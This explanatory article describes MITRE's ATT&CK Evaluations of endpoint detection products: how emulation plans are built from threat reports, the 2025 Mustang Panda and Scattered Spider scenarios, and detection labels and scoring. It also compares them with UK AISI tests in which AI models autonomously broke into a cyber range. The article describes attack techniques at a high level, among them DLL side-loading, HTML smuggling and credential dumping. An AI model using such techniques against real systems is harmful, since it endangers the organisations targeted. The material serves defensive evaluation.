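# MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations of endpoint detection products as a precedent for AI intrusion testing

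## What the ATT&CK Evaluations test, and how an AI intrusion test differs

Since 2018, MITRE, a US non-profit that does research and development for the federal government, has run the ATT&CK Evaluations, which test commercial security software against imitations of real cyberattacks. In each round, MITRE staff carry out the known methods of particular hackers against every participating product in a test network, then publish what each product recorded, flagged or blocked. The industry long regarded the programme as the gold standard of independent security testing (Poireault, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, 2026), although fewer vendors have taken part since 2023.

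UK government researchers now also stage intrusions in test networks, but they give an AI model the attacker's role to find out how far it can break in by itself. Like a MITRE round, such a test uses a purpose-built network and an attack in many stages, and the testers must turn a messy record of events into a result that outsiders can use. MITRE has been working on these problems in public for eight years.

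### What an endpoint product does

Most of the software that MITRE tests is endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. An endpoint is a computer such as a laptop or a server. A company that buys an EDR product installs a small program, called a sensor, on each of its machines. The sensor continuously records which programs start, which files they change, and which other computers they contact. The product searches this record for signs of an attack and raises an alert when it finds some. It can also respond, for instance by stopping a program or cutting the machine off from the network.

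Suppose an intruder has taken over an employee's laptop and runs a command that lists the company's user accounts. Administrators routinely run the same command, so a typical product only records the program, time and user. This record is telemetry, meaning data showing that an action happened, with no judgement that it was malicious. A few minutes later, the intruder reads the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, and copies passwords from it. Few legitimate programs have reason to do that, so the product raises an alert. The telemetry still has some value, because an analyst investigating the alert can search it and find the earlier account listing. MITRE grades these responses on a finer scale, from no data to an alert that identifies the attacker's exact method.

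### The ATT&CK catalogue

MITRE describes what a product detected using terms from ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on the catalogue started in 2013 inside a research project called FMX, which investigated whether data from endpoints could expose intruders already inside a Windows network. The project's researchers used ATT&CK to test their own sensors well before MITRE used it to test commercial products. MITRE released the catalogue to the public in 2015 and draws its entries mainly from published threat intelligence and incident reports.

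The catalogue separates three levels of description, and the password theft on the laptop has a place at each of them. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given moment, here "credential access", meaning getting hold of logins. A technique is the general method of reaching the goal, here dumping credentials from the system. A procedure is the exact way in which somebody carries the method out. MITRE's own example is an attacker who uses PowerShell, the scripting tool that comes with Windows, to inject code into LSASS and scrape the passwords from its memory. (Many techniques also have sub-techniques, which narrow the method down without describing a particular case.)

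Two intruders can carry out the same technique, such as credential dumping, by different procedures, and a product may catch one and miss the other. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* explains that the emulations repeat the same behaviour by different methods, which covers some of this variety. Even so, a detection in the published results is evidence about the procedure MITRE ran and does not establish that the product would catch every other way of using the technique.

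One procedure may also involve several techniques. The PowerShell example counts as use of PowerShell, as process injection and as credential dumping. The tactics don't form a fixed sequence, because an attacker's goals change during an operation and some goals may never come up.

### Why MITRE began testing products

Before 2018, buyers of security software could consult many tests, but each tester had its own process and scoring, and the results were inconsistent, as Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Many of the tests also covered something narrower than an intrusion. In Dark Reading's *MITRE Changes the Game in Security Product Testing*, an executive at Endgame, one of the first vendors to take part in the ATT&CK Evaluations, complained that the established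 laboratories concentrated on whether a product blocked specific malicious files and missed most of what attackers do. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses tools already on the machine may never use such a file.

Relations between vendors and testers were poor as well. In September 2018 NSS Labs, a testing firm, filed an antitrust suit against three security vendors and the industry's testing standards body over a testing protocol. Vendors had meanwhile started to describe their products in ATT&CK's terms, and MITRE offered to check their claims. Frank Duff, the MITRE engineer who led the new programme, said in Dark Reading's *MITRE Evaluates Tools for APT Detection* that customers liked these descriptions but hesitated to take the vendors' word for them.

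MITRE's call for participants closed in April 2018, and the first results, for seven vendors, came out that November. Participation was and still is voluntary, so the results cover only products whose makers chose to enter them. In 2018 vendors paid a fee, but MITRE would not disclose how much. For some years the programme belonged to MITRE Engenuity, a foundation that MITRE set up for work with industry, but the 2025 results appeared under MITRE's own name again. The team is small, with 12 to 15 people in 2025, according to Clancy.

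MITRE declined to name winners from the start. "We're not Consumer Reports," Duff said in Axios' *Mock Chinese attacks test security tools* (2018), referring to the American magazine that rates household goods. He preferred the word "evaluation" to "test". TechTarget's *Mitre enters product testing with Mitre ATT&CK framework*, citing MITRE's announcement, gives the stated aim as helping government sponsors and industry make better-informed decisions and improving the industry's ability to detect threats.

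That second aim is why the vendor is present during the test, which would be odd in an ordinary product test. In a security exercise, the attackers are the red team and the defenders are the blue team, and normally each side hides its moves from the other. In purple teaming, the two work together and share what they did and noticed, to improve the defence. Duff described the 2018 version in SecurityWeek's *MITRE Uses ATT&CK Framework to Evaluate Enterprise Security Products*. MITRE's staff announced each technique as they executed it. The vendor's staff could ask how it was done, and then showed MITRE what the product had detected. Sometimes MITRE suggested where a detection might be.

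Under those rules, a result showed that someone who knew when and where to look could find the evidence in the product, but not whether an analyst without that help would have found it. MITRE now tells vendors less. In an interview excerpted on MITRE's website, Lex Crumpton, the programme's technical lead, said that vendors now get a document setting out the scope and the possible techniques, but do not know which techniques MITRE will pick.

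### A round from start to finish

MITRE Engenuity's overview divides a round into nine stages, the first three of which take place before any vendor accesses the test network. MITRE's intelligence staff choose an adversary after studying current threats, malware samples and public reports. They then write an emulation plan, which sets out the attack's tools and the order of its actions. Developers build the tools and work with an infrastructure team to build the fictional victim's network. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that another group examines the attacker's footprint to determine what a product should be able to detect.

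Next the vendor gets access to the network and installs its product. In 2022 the machines ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to SC Magazine's *How the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK evaluations work* (2022). MITRE then carries out the attack. It works with each vendor separately, so the products do not compete on a shared network.

MITRE runs the attack differently depending on what it wants to learn. In a detection test, products may not block the attack. For the first round, MITRE required every vendor to set its product to issue alerts only, because a product that stopped the intrusion at the first action would have left nothing more to observe. In a protection test, which MITRE added later, products may block. MITRE splits the attack into segments and starts each one as if the previous segment had succeeded, so a product that blocks an early segment is still tested on the later ones.

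Three stages follow the run. First, MITRE reviews the evidence and records a result for each sub-step, a single action within one of the attack's larger steps. In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) counted between 109 and 174 sub-steps in each of the first four rounds. Vendors then see their results and can comment on them. The Endgame executive said in 2018 that his team disagreed with a couple of the findings but thought the process fair. Finally, MITRE puts the results on its website, where anyone can read them.

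### The enterprise rounds

MITRE has completed seven rounds for enterprise products, which companies install on their own networks. It holds separate rounds for managed services, in which a provider's analysts do the monitoring for the customer. The years below are MITRE's own labels for the rounds, and no round is labeled 2021.

| Year | Adversary | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | Chinese espionage group |
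| 2019 | APT29 | Russian espionage group |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | Criminal groups that steal from banks and from retail and hospitality businesses |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | Criminal ransomware group; Russian state group known for destructive attacks |
| 2023 | Turla | Russian espionage group |
| 2024 | LockBit and CL0P; North Korean hackers | Two ransomware operations; state-sponsored attacks on macOS |
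| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | Criminal group that relies on social engineering; Chinese state espionage group |

"APT" in the first two names stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a capable intruder that gets into a network and stays there. MITRE started with one such group and has since widened the range. MITRE (2022) paired a gang that had attacked hospitals and large corporations with a state group intent on destruction, and MITRE (2024) announced its first emulated attack on Apple's macOS. The 2025 round was the first to emulate an attack in cloud infrastructure and the first to include reconnaissance, in which an attacker gathers information about the target (MITRE, 2025). In March 2026 MITRE was explaining to vendors how to join the next round, for which it promised a unified scoring framework (MITRE, *RSAC 2026*, 2026).

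The adversary changes each round, so a product's results from two rounds do not show whether it has improved. Clancy has said that he does not regard the series as a benchmark over time. The programme does support comparisons between products within a single round.

### Which side stays the same

In each round, MITRE chooses the adversary, the plan and the tools, then runs the same attack against every product. If one product raises an alert at a given sub-step and another only stores telemetry, the difference comes from the products or how their vendors set them up.

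An AI intrusion test holds the defence constant and varies the attacker. The tester builds a cyber range, an isolated network for practising or testing attacks, and has one AI model after another try to break into it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. All three attacked the same network, so the difference in results comes from the models. The test had no emulation plan, and AISI had not deliberately planted a route through the network, so the models had to find their own.

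A MITRE round tests every product that entered against the same attack, whereas an AI intrusion test has different models attack the same network. MITRE changes the attack by picking another adversary for the next round, and AISI changed the network by building harder ranges after a model first completed an earlier one, The Last Ones, in the spring of 2026.

The two kinds of result also serve different readers. A company choosing security software can use the ATT&CK results to compare how the products on its shortlist handled the same attack. The Zero Energy result doesn't compare products, but it helps organisations judge the threat. Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

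## Turning reports on a named hacking group into a scripted attack

MITRE's staff write the emulation plan for each round mainly from public reports on real intrusions. A report may describe a group's malware in great detail but include very little about what the intruders did once they were inside. The staff therefore have to select and combine material, and sometimes guess.

### From reports to a plan

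In *Becoming a Dark Knight*, team members Self and Esprit (2023) explained how the team chooses an adversary. They look for a group with enough recent reporting, techniques that suit the aims of the exercise, and enough variety to fill more than one plan. They also consider whether their developers can build the attack. Requiring recent reporting favors groups that investigators have already caught and written about.

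Their worked example was Blind Eagle, a group that attacks organisations in Latin America and Spain. MITRE has not used this group in an enterprise round. The plan has five steps, from sending a phishing email to stealing browser cookies and accessing online banking. Next to each step, the planners listed the software it requires and the reports that support it. The developers then checked the plan for anything it left out, such as the working mail server needed for an attack that starts with an email.

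MITRE has rules for filling gaps that concern the attacker's behaviour. The team checks whether a proposed substitute appears in ATT&CK, whether the same group did something similar in another campaign, and whether the group uses open-source tools that could supply the missing detail. If the developers and the intelligence analysts disagree, the analysts decide.

An older plan, the *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan* (2017), shows how much guessing this can involve. In it, Korban, Miller and colleagues described the group that MITRE later emulated in its first round. They used sources they could cross-check where possible, and printed their own guesses in italics to distinguish them from evidence. They warned that public reports may be wrong, and that information about what attackers do inside a target, and why, is hard to get. The later stages of an emulated intrusion therefore tend to rest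 on weaker evidence than the break-in.

### Substitute tools

MITRE often can't use a group's own malware because, as Korban and colleagues explained, it may have hidden functions, adapt poorly to a new network, or depend on a control server that only the attackers possess. They recommended replacing APT3's custom programs with Metasploit or Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that professional security testers use, but noted that substitutes leave different traces, including file fingerprints and network traffic. Because a detection product may recognise an attack by those traces, it could catch the substitute and miss the original, or the reverse.

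MITRE has since imitated real malware more closely. For the 2025 round, its developers wrote their own versions of PlugX and ToneShell, two pieces of malware associated with Mustang Panda, according to MITRE's *Mustang Panda Resources*. These versions behave much like the originals, but their code is new, so a product can't identify them just by matching files against a list of known malware.

The imitation can extend to which Windows functions a group uses. Blind Eagle hides its code by process hollowing, which means starting a legitimate program and replacing its contents in memory. Self and Esprit compared several reports and found that the group used different functions from those in a commonly documented version of the technique. They set out to reproduce the group's own procedure, which is more useful for testing products that watch for particular functions.

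### Order and variation

A plan puts the actions in an order that an intruder could follow. MITRE's *APT29 / Cozy Bear / The Dukes Emulation Plan* (2020) has two scenarios, one for each day of the test, because the group worked at two speeds. On the first day, the attacker grabs files quickly, then realises the victim is valuable and switches to stealthier tools. The second day is slow and methodical throughout. In the first scenario, the attacker steals passwords in step six and uses them in step eight to reach another computer. In step ten, MITRE restarts the original machine to imitate the passage of time, which sets off the malware the attacker left behind.

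The sub-steps are small. In the first step of the APT29 scenario, they include a user opening a disguised file, the malware connecting to the attacker's server, and the attacker starting two command-line programs on the victim's machine.

The planners also repeat techniques using different procedures. *Game of clones* (2025), by participating vendor Sophos, describes an example from the Mustang Panda scenario. The attacker twice uploaded stolen files with curl, a common file-transfer program, first using a renamed copy the attacker had brought and then the copy that comes with Windows. A detection that depends on the program's usual name would miss the renamed copy.

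MITRE also plans for its own tools failing, because operators who had to improvise could give one vendor a different test from the next. Its *Mustang Panda Scenario Alternative Steps* gives them a prepared way to continue if, for instance, the malware does not install properly.

### What vendors know beforehand

For the early product rounds, MITRE announced the adversary long before it published the results. It named Carbanak and FIN7 in February 2020 and published the results in April 2021. For the APT29 round, it also invited outsiders to contribute intelligence. Kaspersky, Microsoft and SentinelOne did so, and MITRE had already tested Microsoft's and SentinelOne's products in the first round. Vendors with an interest in the results therefore helped supply the material for the attack.

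Later announcements were less specific. In January 2024, MITRE Engenuity (2024) gave the themes as ransomware and North Korean attacks on macOS. Before the 2025 results, Cynet, another participant, quoted MITRE's descriptions of a Chinese espionage group and a "Financially-Motivated Cybercriminal Collective" that targets cloud systems. Even descriptions like these considerably narrow the list of possible groups for a company that tracks hackers.

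Vendors get the scope document, which does not reveal the techniques MITRE chose, and they see the victim network when they install their products. They cannot access the machines from which MITRE attacks. They still get far more notice than a real victim does. In its 2022 evaluation of managed services, by contrast, MITRE did not announce the adversary, and Red Canary, one of the providers, called the evaluation a "closed book test".

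### From five Windows machines to a hybrid network

According to AttackIQ's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations of Cyber Security Products*, the first test network had a file server, three test machines and a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and logins in a Windows network. The APT3 attack used 56 techniques. The first APT29 scenario in 2019 also ran entirely on Windows, with one domain controller and two workstations.

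The Carbanak and FIN7 round added Linux and had about 174 steps over two days, one day for each group, according to Trend Micro's *The Storybook Approach to MITRE ATT&CK*. In 2024 MITRE added macOS and replaced the long intrusion with several smaller emulations, which it said would allow a "more nuanced and targeted evaluation". It chose ransomware because of the damage it does across industries, and North Korea because its hackers were increasingly attacking Macs.

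The changes in 2025 were larger. MITRE's *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations* lists 14 virtual machines in the detection test's network, 11 for the company's premises and three for its cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The protection tests had a separate network. The 2025 evaluation also added the reconnaissance tactic, which in practice meant phishing. But the attack was shorter than in 2020, with 90 steps by the vendor Cybereason's count.

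One of the scenarios also began on an unmanaged device, a computer without the company's security software. Real networks have many, such as contractors' laptops and employees' own machines. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that they were a blind spot for many of the products. A product can't record activity on a machine that doesn't have its sensor, so it has to detect the intrusion elsewhere, such as in login records or on the next computer the attacker reaches. Several vendors therefore entered combinations of products that covered the network, identities or cloud as well as endpoints.

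### The Mustang Panda scenario

The Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda has been active since at least 2012. *Scenario Overview* divides MITRE's 2025 imitation of the group into nine steps, which form two separate attacks on the same fictional company.

The first attack takes up six steps:

1. **Initial access.** An employee opens a document attached to an email, follows a link in it and downloads an archive. A shortcut inside the archive starts a legitimate program, which loads the attacker's code along with its own. This is DLL side-loading, a way to run malware under cover of trusted software. The code then moves into a normal Windows process and connects to the attacker's server.
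2. **Discovery.** The attacker lists network connections and scans for other machines, finding a file server and the domain controller.
3. **Lateral movement.** Using a remote administration tool, the attacker gets onto the domain controller and opens a second connection there through Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software.
4. **Credential access.** The attacker copies the database containing the company's password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords) and sends it out for cracking elsewhere.
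5. **Persistence.** Back on the first computer, the attacker arranges for the malware and the second connection to start again automatically.
6. **Collection and exfiltration.** The attacker packs documents from the file server into archives and uploads them.

In step seven, a different employee receives an email leading to a web page that assembles a malicious installer inside the browser, a trick called HTML smuggling. The installer shows the employee a harmless PDF while side-loading PlugX. In the last two steps, the attacker collects and uploads files from this computer, then deletes the malware and its traces.

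### How closely the scenarios match real campaigns

Sophos compared these steps with published reports and found many close matches. In the first attack, the malware moves from process to process almost exactly as a Trend Micro report on ToneShell describes. The use of Visual Studio Code, the theft of the password database and the naming style of a scheduled task resemble a campaign that Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described in 2024. In the second attack, the smuggling page contains the same disguised text as a real sample, but split at different points.

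These steps match individual parts of several campaigns. MITRE combined malware from one report with remote access from another, so the whole sequence may not have occurred in any single intrusion. The APT29 plan is also a composite, since its first day draws on five malware families.

The mismatches that Sophos found are mostly in how the parts of the attack connect. The attacker goes directly from the first employee's computer to the domain controller using the same account. Normally an intruder would first have to steal an administrator's password or otherwise gain higher privileges. Sophos called the shortcut "somewhat atypical" but suggested that, because the group often picks its targets carefully, its first victim might already have those privileges. Buyers therefore can't learn from this part of the attack whether a product would have caught the skipped step.

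The scripted attack also included less discovery than Sophos would have expected, since intruders usually explore a network in more detail after breaking in. Sophos again acknowledged a possible reason, which was that a stealthy group might run only a few commands. But each extra command gives a product another chance to detect the intruder, so the short version may have been harder to detect than a typical intrusion.

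The third discrepancy probably made the test easier. In the second attack, MITRE again used an archiving program and curl to collect and upload files. PlugX can do both jobs itself, and Sophos thought its built-in functions would be harder to detect. Sophos didn't know why MITRE had repeated the tools. It may partly be because MITRE varies its procedures, since the second attack collected files locally and used Windows' own copy of curl, but this variation still left out PlugX's built-in functions.

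### Scattered Spider and the freedom to improvise

The other 2025 scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a loose criminal collective. Trend Micro's *Key Insights on SHADOW-AETHER-015 and Earth Preta* describes an attack that starts on the unmanaged workstation, where a fake login page captures an employee's credentials and the session cookie that proves the employee has already logged in. The attacker uses these to enter the company's systems, explores them and moves into its AWS account. There the attacker creates a new administrator and a new server, looks for stored passwords, and finally copies company data to outside storage.

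Much of this agrees with reports on the group, including its habit of downloading public tools from their original websites. In other places, MITRE used techniques similar to the reported ones. Sophos knew of no report that Scattered Spider had used AWS's remote-command feature as the scenario did, but the group had reportedly used the equivalent on Microsoft's Azure. Researchers had seen the group search SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, whereas MITRE's attacker searched a shared drive. The scenario left out password-stealing malware, which investigators had found in the group's real intrusions.

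Sophos considered such choices credible because the group readily changes its methods. This gave MITRE more freedom than it had with Mustang Panda. It also makes it harder to test whether the scripted attack is faithful to the group, because few choices would be clearly wrong if a group will use almost any suitable tool.

In the test network, the company's "on-premises" computers were virtual machines in the same AWS organisation as its cloud servers, an arrangement Sophos called atypical. An attacker who controlled the AWS account could therefore run commands on those computers through AWS, which would not be possible in many real companies.

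### What the realism is worth

Sophos judged the overall realism to be high. It took part in the test and advertises its results, so it has some interest in the test being well regarded, but its comparison is detailed enough for readers to check against the original reports. Based on that comparison, MITRE reproduces documented procedures well but is less reliable at combining them into a realistic intrusion.

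More fundamentally, the plans can contain only what somebody has discovered and published. MITRE describes the Mustang Panda scenario as based on the intelligence "available at the time". The group has kept changing its methods. Trend Micro reports that in 2025 it was spreading malware through USB drives to reach computers isolated from the internet, whereas both of MITRE's attacks began with phishing emails. Intrusions that nobody noticed would be the most demanding test of a detection product, but they leave no reports to work from.

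Advance notice adds to the problem, because a vendor that knows or can guess the adversary can read the same reports as MITRE and check that its product detects what they describe. In 2025, Trend Micro took part in a round whose first Mustang Panda attack seems to borrow heavily from its own research. There is no sign that this gave it an unfair advantage, as its competitors could read the research too. But a good result in these rounds is best read as evidence that a product can catch known behaviour when its maker has had time to prepare, and is much weaker evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar attacker without warning.

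MITRE accepts these limits partly because ATT&CK contains too many techniques, each with too many possible procedures, for anyone to test them all. According to MITRE Engenuity, following a real adversary narrows the choice to behaviour that matters in practice and puts it in a logical order. One group can also stand in for others. Frank Duff argued in CyberScoop's *MITRE asks vendors to do more to detect stealthy hacks* that different adversaries implement many techniques in similar ways. He wanted the APT29 round to test PowerShell monitoring because many groups were hiding their activity there.

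MITRE thus chooses adversaries partly to steer the industry. It picked APT29 to complement APT3, whose techniques were noisier, and has said that it selects groups that "push the market" toward better security. Preparation by vendors helps with this goal. If a company improves its detection of PowerShell attacks because it expects APT29, its customers benefit whether or not the score reflects how the product would have done without warning. Lex Crumpton has likewise said that MITRE cares less about grades than about improving products and companies' defences. The announced rounds are a poor guide for a buyer who wants to know how a product handles unexpected attacks.

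### The public library

MITRE publishes the plans from completed rounds in an online library, where anyone can examine or reuse them. According to MITRE's *ATT&CK Evaluations Library Overview*, each plan has a summary of the intelligence on the group, with references, and an outline of how the attack unfolds. It also has detailed instructions in two versions, one for people and one that software can execute. A company can run the whole attack, or a single part of it, against its own defences.

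The 2025 entry also contains the setup files for the test network and the source code for MITRE's imitation malware. MITRE removed the compiled programs for security reasons, so users have to build them from the source, and it permits their use only for authorised testing and research. A related library from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which began within MITRE Engenuity, offers full plans and shorter "micro" plans for behaviour that several groups share.

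Publishing the plans lets outsiders check MITRE's work and lets vendors practise between rounds. MITRE changes the adversary each time, so an old plan doesn't reveal the next one, although many techniques will recur. Because the plans are public, they may also be in AI models' training data.

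## How each detection is categorised and counted

Endpoint detection products display the same event in very different ways. One may raise an alert with a paragraph of explanation, while another adds a line to a searchable log. To compare them after the scripted attack, MITRE gives each response a label from a short list of detection categories. The percentages that vendors advertise are based on counts of these labels, so their meaning depends on how MITRE assigns the labels and adds them up.

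### From a screen to a label

MITRE's evaluators carried out the attack, so they already know what happened at each sub-step. They look in the product for evidence of it, such as an alert or a search result. Since the 2020 round, MITRE has set criteria for each sub-step that the evidence must meet. CyCraft's *Your Complete Introductory Guide to Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation Results* points out that a product can therefore show something relevant and still be labelled None.

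The Chinese security company NSFOCUS compiled MITRE's rules for the first four rounds. Under these rules, the evidence must concern the action under test, so an alert about something else doesn't count even if it appears at the right moment. The evidence must also show that the action happened. Some products can examine a malicious file and list what it could do, but MITRE gives no credit for such a list because it doesn't show what the file did on the machine.

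The result may also depend on who searches the product's console for detections. SentinelOne, a frequent participant, said that in 2024 MITRE's analysts operated the console instead of leaving it to the vendors' staff, according to Channel Post MEA's *SentinelOne Again Sets the Standard In MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations*. This brings the test closer to normal use.

### The five main categories

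Take again the intruder who lists the company's user accounts from an employee's laptop. In ATT&CK's terms, the technique is account discovery and the tactic is discovery, meaning that the attacker is learning about the network. Under the rules for the 2020 and 2022 rounds, a product could get any of five labels for this sub-step:

| Label | What the product shows about the account listing |
|---|---|
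| None | Nothing that meets the criteria |
| Telemetry | A record of the command, the user and the machine, with no judgement |
| General | A note that the command is suspicious, with little or no explanation |
| Tactic | A note that somebody is exploring the network, without the method |
| Technique | A note that somebody listed the user accounts, with details of how |

General, Tactic and Technique are analytic detections because the product has interpreted the data. The vendor doesn't have to use ATT&CK's exact terms to get the Technique label, but since 2020 a tag with only the technique's catalogue number has not been enough, and the product has to connect its description to the action under test.

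MITRE used another label, Not Applicable, for machines on which a vendor had said in advance that it would not install a sensor. In 2020 this applied to seven of the 29 vendors, which skipped the optional Linux part. CyCraft notes that these seven vendors were scored on 162 sub-steps instead of 174, so the vendors' percentages within one round did not all have the same denominator.

MITRE can also add a modifier to a label. The modifier Delayed means that the detection came late because it needed further processing. If a vendor's servers analysed the day's records overnight and flagged the account listing the next morning, MITRE would add Delayed to the category. It doesn't use the modifier for the short time that any product needs to load its data, or for delays caused by faults in the test network. Jiang, in *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results*, counted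 21 vendors out of 29 with at least one delayed detection in 2020. The other main modifier marks detections that a vendor obtained by changing its product's configuration after the test began.

### How the categories changed

The first round, in 2018, also used None and Telemetry, but the four labels above them were different. Indicator of Compromise meant the product had recognised a known trace, such as the address of the attacker's server. Enrichment meant a simple rule had added a helpful tag to a record. The top two labels, General Behavior and Specific Behavior, required an alert based on more complex logic, and a Specific Behavior alert also had to describe the technique.

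These labels depended partly on how a product had reached its conclusion. In 2019 MITRE switched to sorting detections by what the analyst could learn from them. It dropped Indicator of Compromise and Enrichment, and replaced the two Behavior labels with General, Tactic and Technique. It now used a separate modifier to record whether the product had raised an alert. Another modifier, Correlated (called Tainted in 2018), showed that the product had linked an action to something it had already flagged.

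MITRE removed both modifiers in 2020. Jiang, a researcher at the participating vendor CyCraft, explained that vendors present alerts and correlations too differently for MITRE to measure them uniformly. MITRE instead described each vendor's approach to both in words. From then on, a product could earn a Technique label without drawing an analyst's attention to the action.

One of MITRE's examples shows how much these changes mattered. A product adds the tag "Discovery" to a record when somebody runs certain commands. This was labelled Enrichment under the 2018 rules and Tactic under the 2019 rules, while the 2020 rules required more than a tag.

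MITRE made a larger change in 2024, when it abolished the Telemetry category. According to Palo Alto Networks, which took part that year, MITRE wanted to prioritise detections that analysts could act on over raw data. ESET, another participant, reported that MITRE also left some sub-steps unevaluated and used others to test for false positives. In 2025 MITRE kept the General, Tactic and Technique categories but, according to Sophos, a product had to generate an alert to get any of them. MITRE said it had rebalanced the evaluation towards "high-fidelity alerts" to reduce the number of alerts analysts have to deal with.

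A product that records the account listing without raising an alert would therefore have received Telemetry in 2022 and None in 2025. Sophos's version of the 2025 definitions reflects this, describing None as "no detection, potential visibility".

### From every detection to the best one

Until 2020 MITRE recorded several detections for a single sub-step. If a product logged the account listing, flagged it as suspicious and later identified the technique, all three went into the results. That year MITRE introduced four summary figures. Detection count was the total number of detections. Telemetry coverage was the number of sub-steps with telemetry, analytic coverage was the number with at least one analytic detection, and visibility was the number with either.

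Jiang found it odd that MITRE, which had promised not to score products, had indirectly created a score. He also warned that a high detection count might only mean that a product was noisy.

In 2022 MITRE began recording only the most informative detection for each sub-step. Each visible sub-step then counted once, as either telemetry or analytic, and MITRE dropped the detection count because it would always have equalled visibility. According to data compiled by Shen and colleagues, the 29 products in the 2020 round made 7,350 detections over 174 sub-steps, or about 1.5 per product per sub-step. The 30 products in 2022 made 3,098 over 109 sub-steps, or slightly under one per product per sub-step. Most of the drop in total detections reflects the new way of counting and the shorter attack.

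The new method stopped vendors from gaining credit by flagging the same action repeatedly. But it also removed some evidence of how noisy a product was, since a sub-step with one clear alert now counted the same as a sub-step with one clear alert and ten vague ones.

### Four measures and a worked example

Shen and colleagues analysed 16,400 detections from the first four rounds, covering 37 vendors. They objected that a product that gave only vague warnings could score as well under MITRE's summary figures as one that identified every technique, and that late detections counted the same as prompt ones. They kept visibility and analytic coverage as ratios and added measures they called confidence and quality.

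Suppose a product faces 100 sub-steps and misses 10, leaving 90 visible. Of these, 60 are labelled Technique, 10 Tactic, 5 General and 15 Telemetry. Nine of the 90 also carry a modifier for delay or a configuration change.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Visible sub-steps ÷ all sub-steps | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 |
| Analytic coverage | Sub-steps with an analytic detection ÷ visible sub-steps | 75 ÷ 90 = 0.83 |
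| Confidence | (4 × Technique + 3 × Tactic + 2 × General + Telemetry) ÷ (4 × visible sub-steps) | 295 ÷ 360 = 0.82 |
| Quality | Visible sub-steps without a modifier ÷ visible sub-steps | 81 ÷ 90 = 0.90 |

Only visibility has all the sub-steps in its denominator. The other three measures cover only the actions the product recorded and show how well it handled them.

This matters most for analytic coverage, because MITRE uses that name for a different figure. MITRE counts the sub-steps with an analytic detection, and vendors divide that count by the total in the round. Sophos, for example, reported its 2023 result as 140 of 143 sub-steps, or 98%. The imaginary product would score 75% by that method instead of 83%.

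The gap widens as visibility falls. A product that recorded only ten of the 100 sub-steps but flagged all ten would score 100% on Shen and colleagues' measure and 10% on MITRE's. In the 2020 round, FireEye's product flagged 90.3% of the sub-steps it recorded, but its visibility was 78.2%, so it flagged about 71% of all sub-steps.

Confidence has a different weakness, which is that it depends on weights Shen and colleagues chose intuitively and said others could adjust. A Technique detection counts twice as much as a General detection and four times as much as telemetry. A product that identified the technique for 30 of 90 visible sub-steps and only logged the other 60 would score 0.50, the same as a product that gave a vague, General-level warning about all 90, although analysts would have a very different experience with each.

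Quality penalises every modifier equally. A detection that arrived late without any change by the vendor lowers the score as much as one that appeared only after the vendor had rewritten a rule. MITRE's data would not have allowed a much finer measure of lateness because, as the researchers complained, the Delayed modifier doesn't record the length of the delay.

### What products recorded and what they flagged

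Most products recorded most of the attack, and in the 2022 round three-quarters of them had visibility above 80%. They were best at recording which programs ran and what changed in the system's settings, and had more difficulty with network traffic. In 2020, only about 40% of the products recorded the attackers' use of encrypted channels or of common protocols such as HTTPS.

Recording an action and recognising it as part of an attack were separate abilities. In 2020, 95.2% of the results for email collection showed at least telemetry, but only 37.5% of those marked the activity as suspicious. The attacker's activity blended in because mail programs routinely read email. Only 42.9% of the results for manipulation of access tokens, which Windows uses to track what each user may do, showed at least telemetry. But when products did record this manipulation, they flagged it 80.6% of the time,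 because it has few innocent explanations.

Vendors also made different choices. CrowdStrike's product recorded more of the 2020 attack than FireEye's but flagged less than half of what it recorded. MITRE did not measure false positives in those rounds, so readers can't tell from the data which approach was better for customers.

From 2020 to 2022, average analytic coverage for the techniques tested rose from 69.8% to 85.5%, and the median confidence score rose from 72% to about 88%. Shen and colleagues interpreted this as progress across the industry. Progress probably explains some of the rise, but MITRE had also changed the adversaries, shortened the attack and begun recording only the best detection.

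The results for one technique, Archive Collected Data, show why the comparison is difficult. Attackers often pack stolen files into an archive before sending them out. Every product recorded this in 2020, but only one of 30 did in 2022. The industry is very unlikely to have lost this ability in two years. Shen and colleagues attributed the difference to the procedures used, and concluded that a technique is too broad a unit for measuring coverage.

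### Joining the steps of an attack

A list of sub-steps also doesn't show how they are connected. An analyst who finds stolen passwords on one machine wants to trace the theft back to the email that started it, but a gap in the record can make that impossible.

Shen and colleagues tested for such gaps using the 2022 attack. They drew it as a graph, linking two actions if one had started the program that carried out the other, or if one had written a file that the other read. They left out features that don't connect to anything, such as the encryption of a channel. Then they removed the actions that each product had failed to record and checked whether the remaining ones were still connected.

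The attack involved six computers, so a sufficiently complete record should have formed six chains, or five for products without a Linux sensor. Of the 30 products, 25 passed. The records of the other five broke into too many chains, including 13 for Rapid7's product, 11 for Cylance's and 10 for Cisco's.

The researchers drew the links themselves using the published attack plan, so this tested the recorded data. It shows that 25 products had recorded enough for someone to reconstruct the attack on each machine, but not that the products would have displayed it that way. The researchers also noticed that SentinelOne's screenshots showed detections as part of a connected chain, while Deep Instinct's did not.
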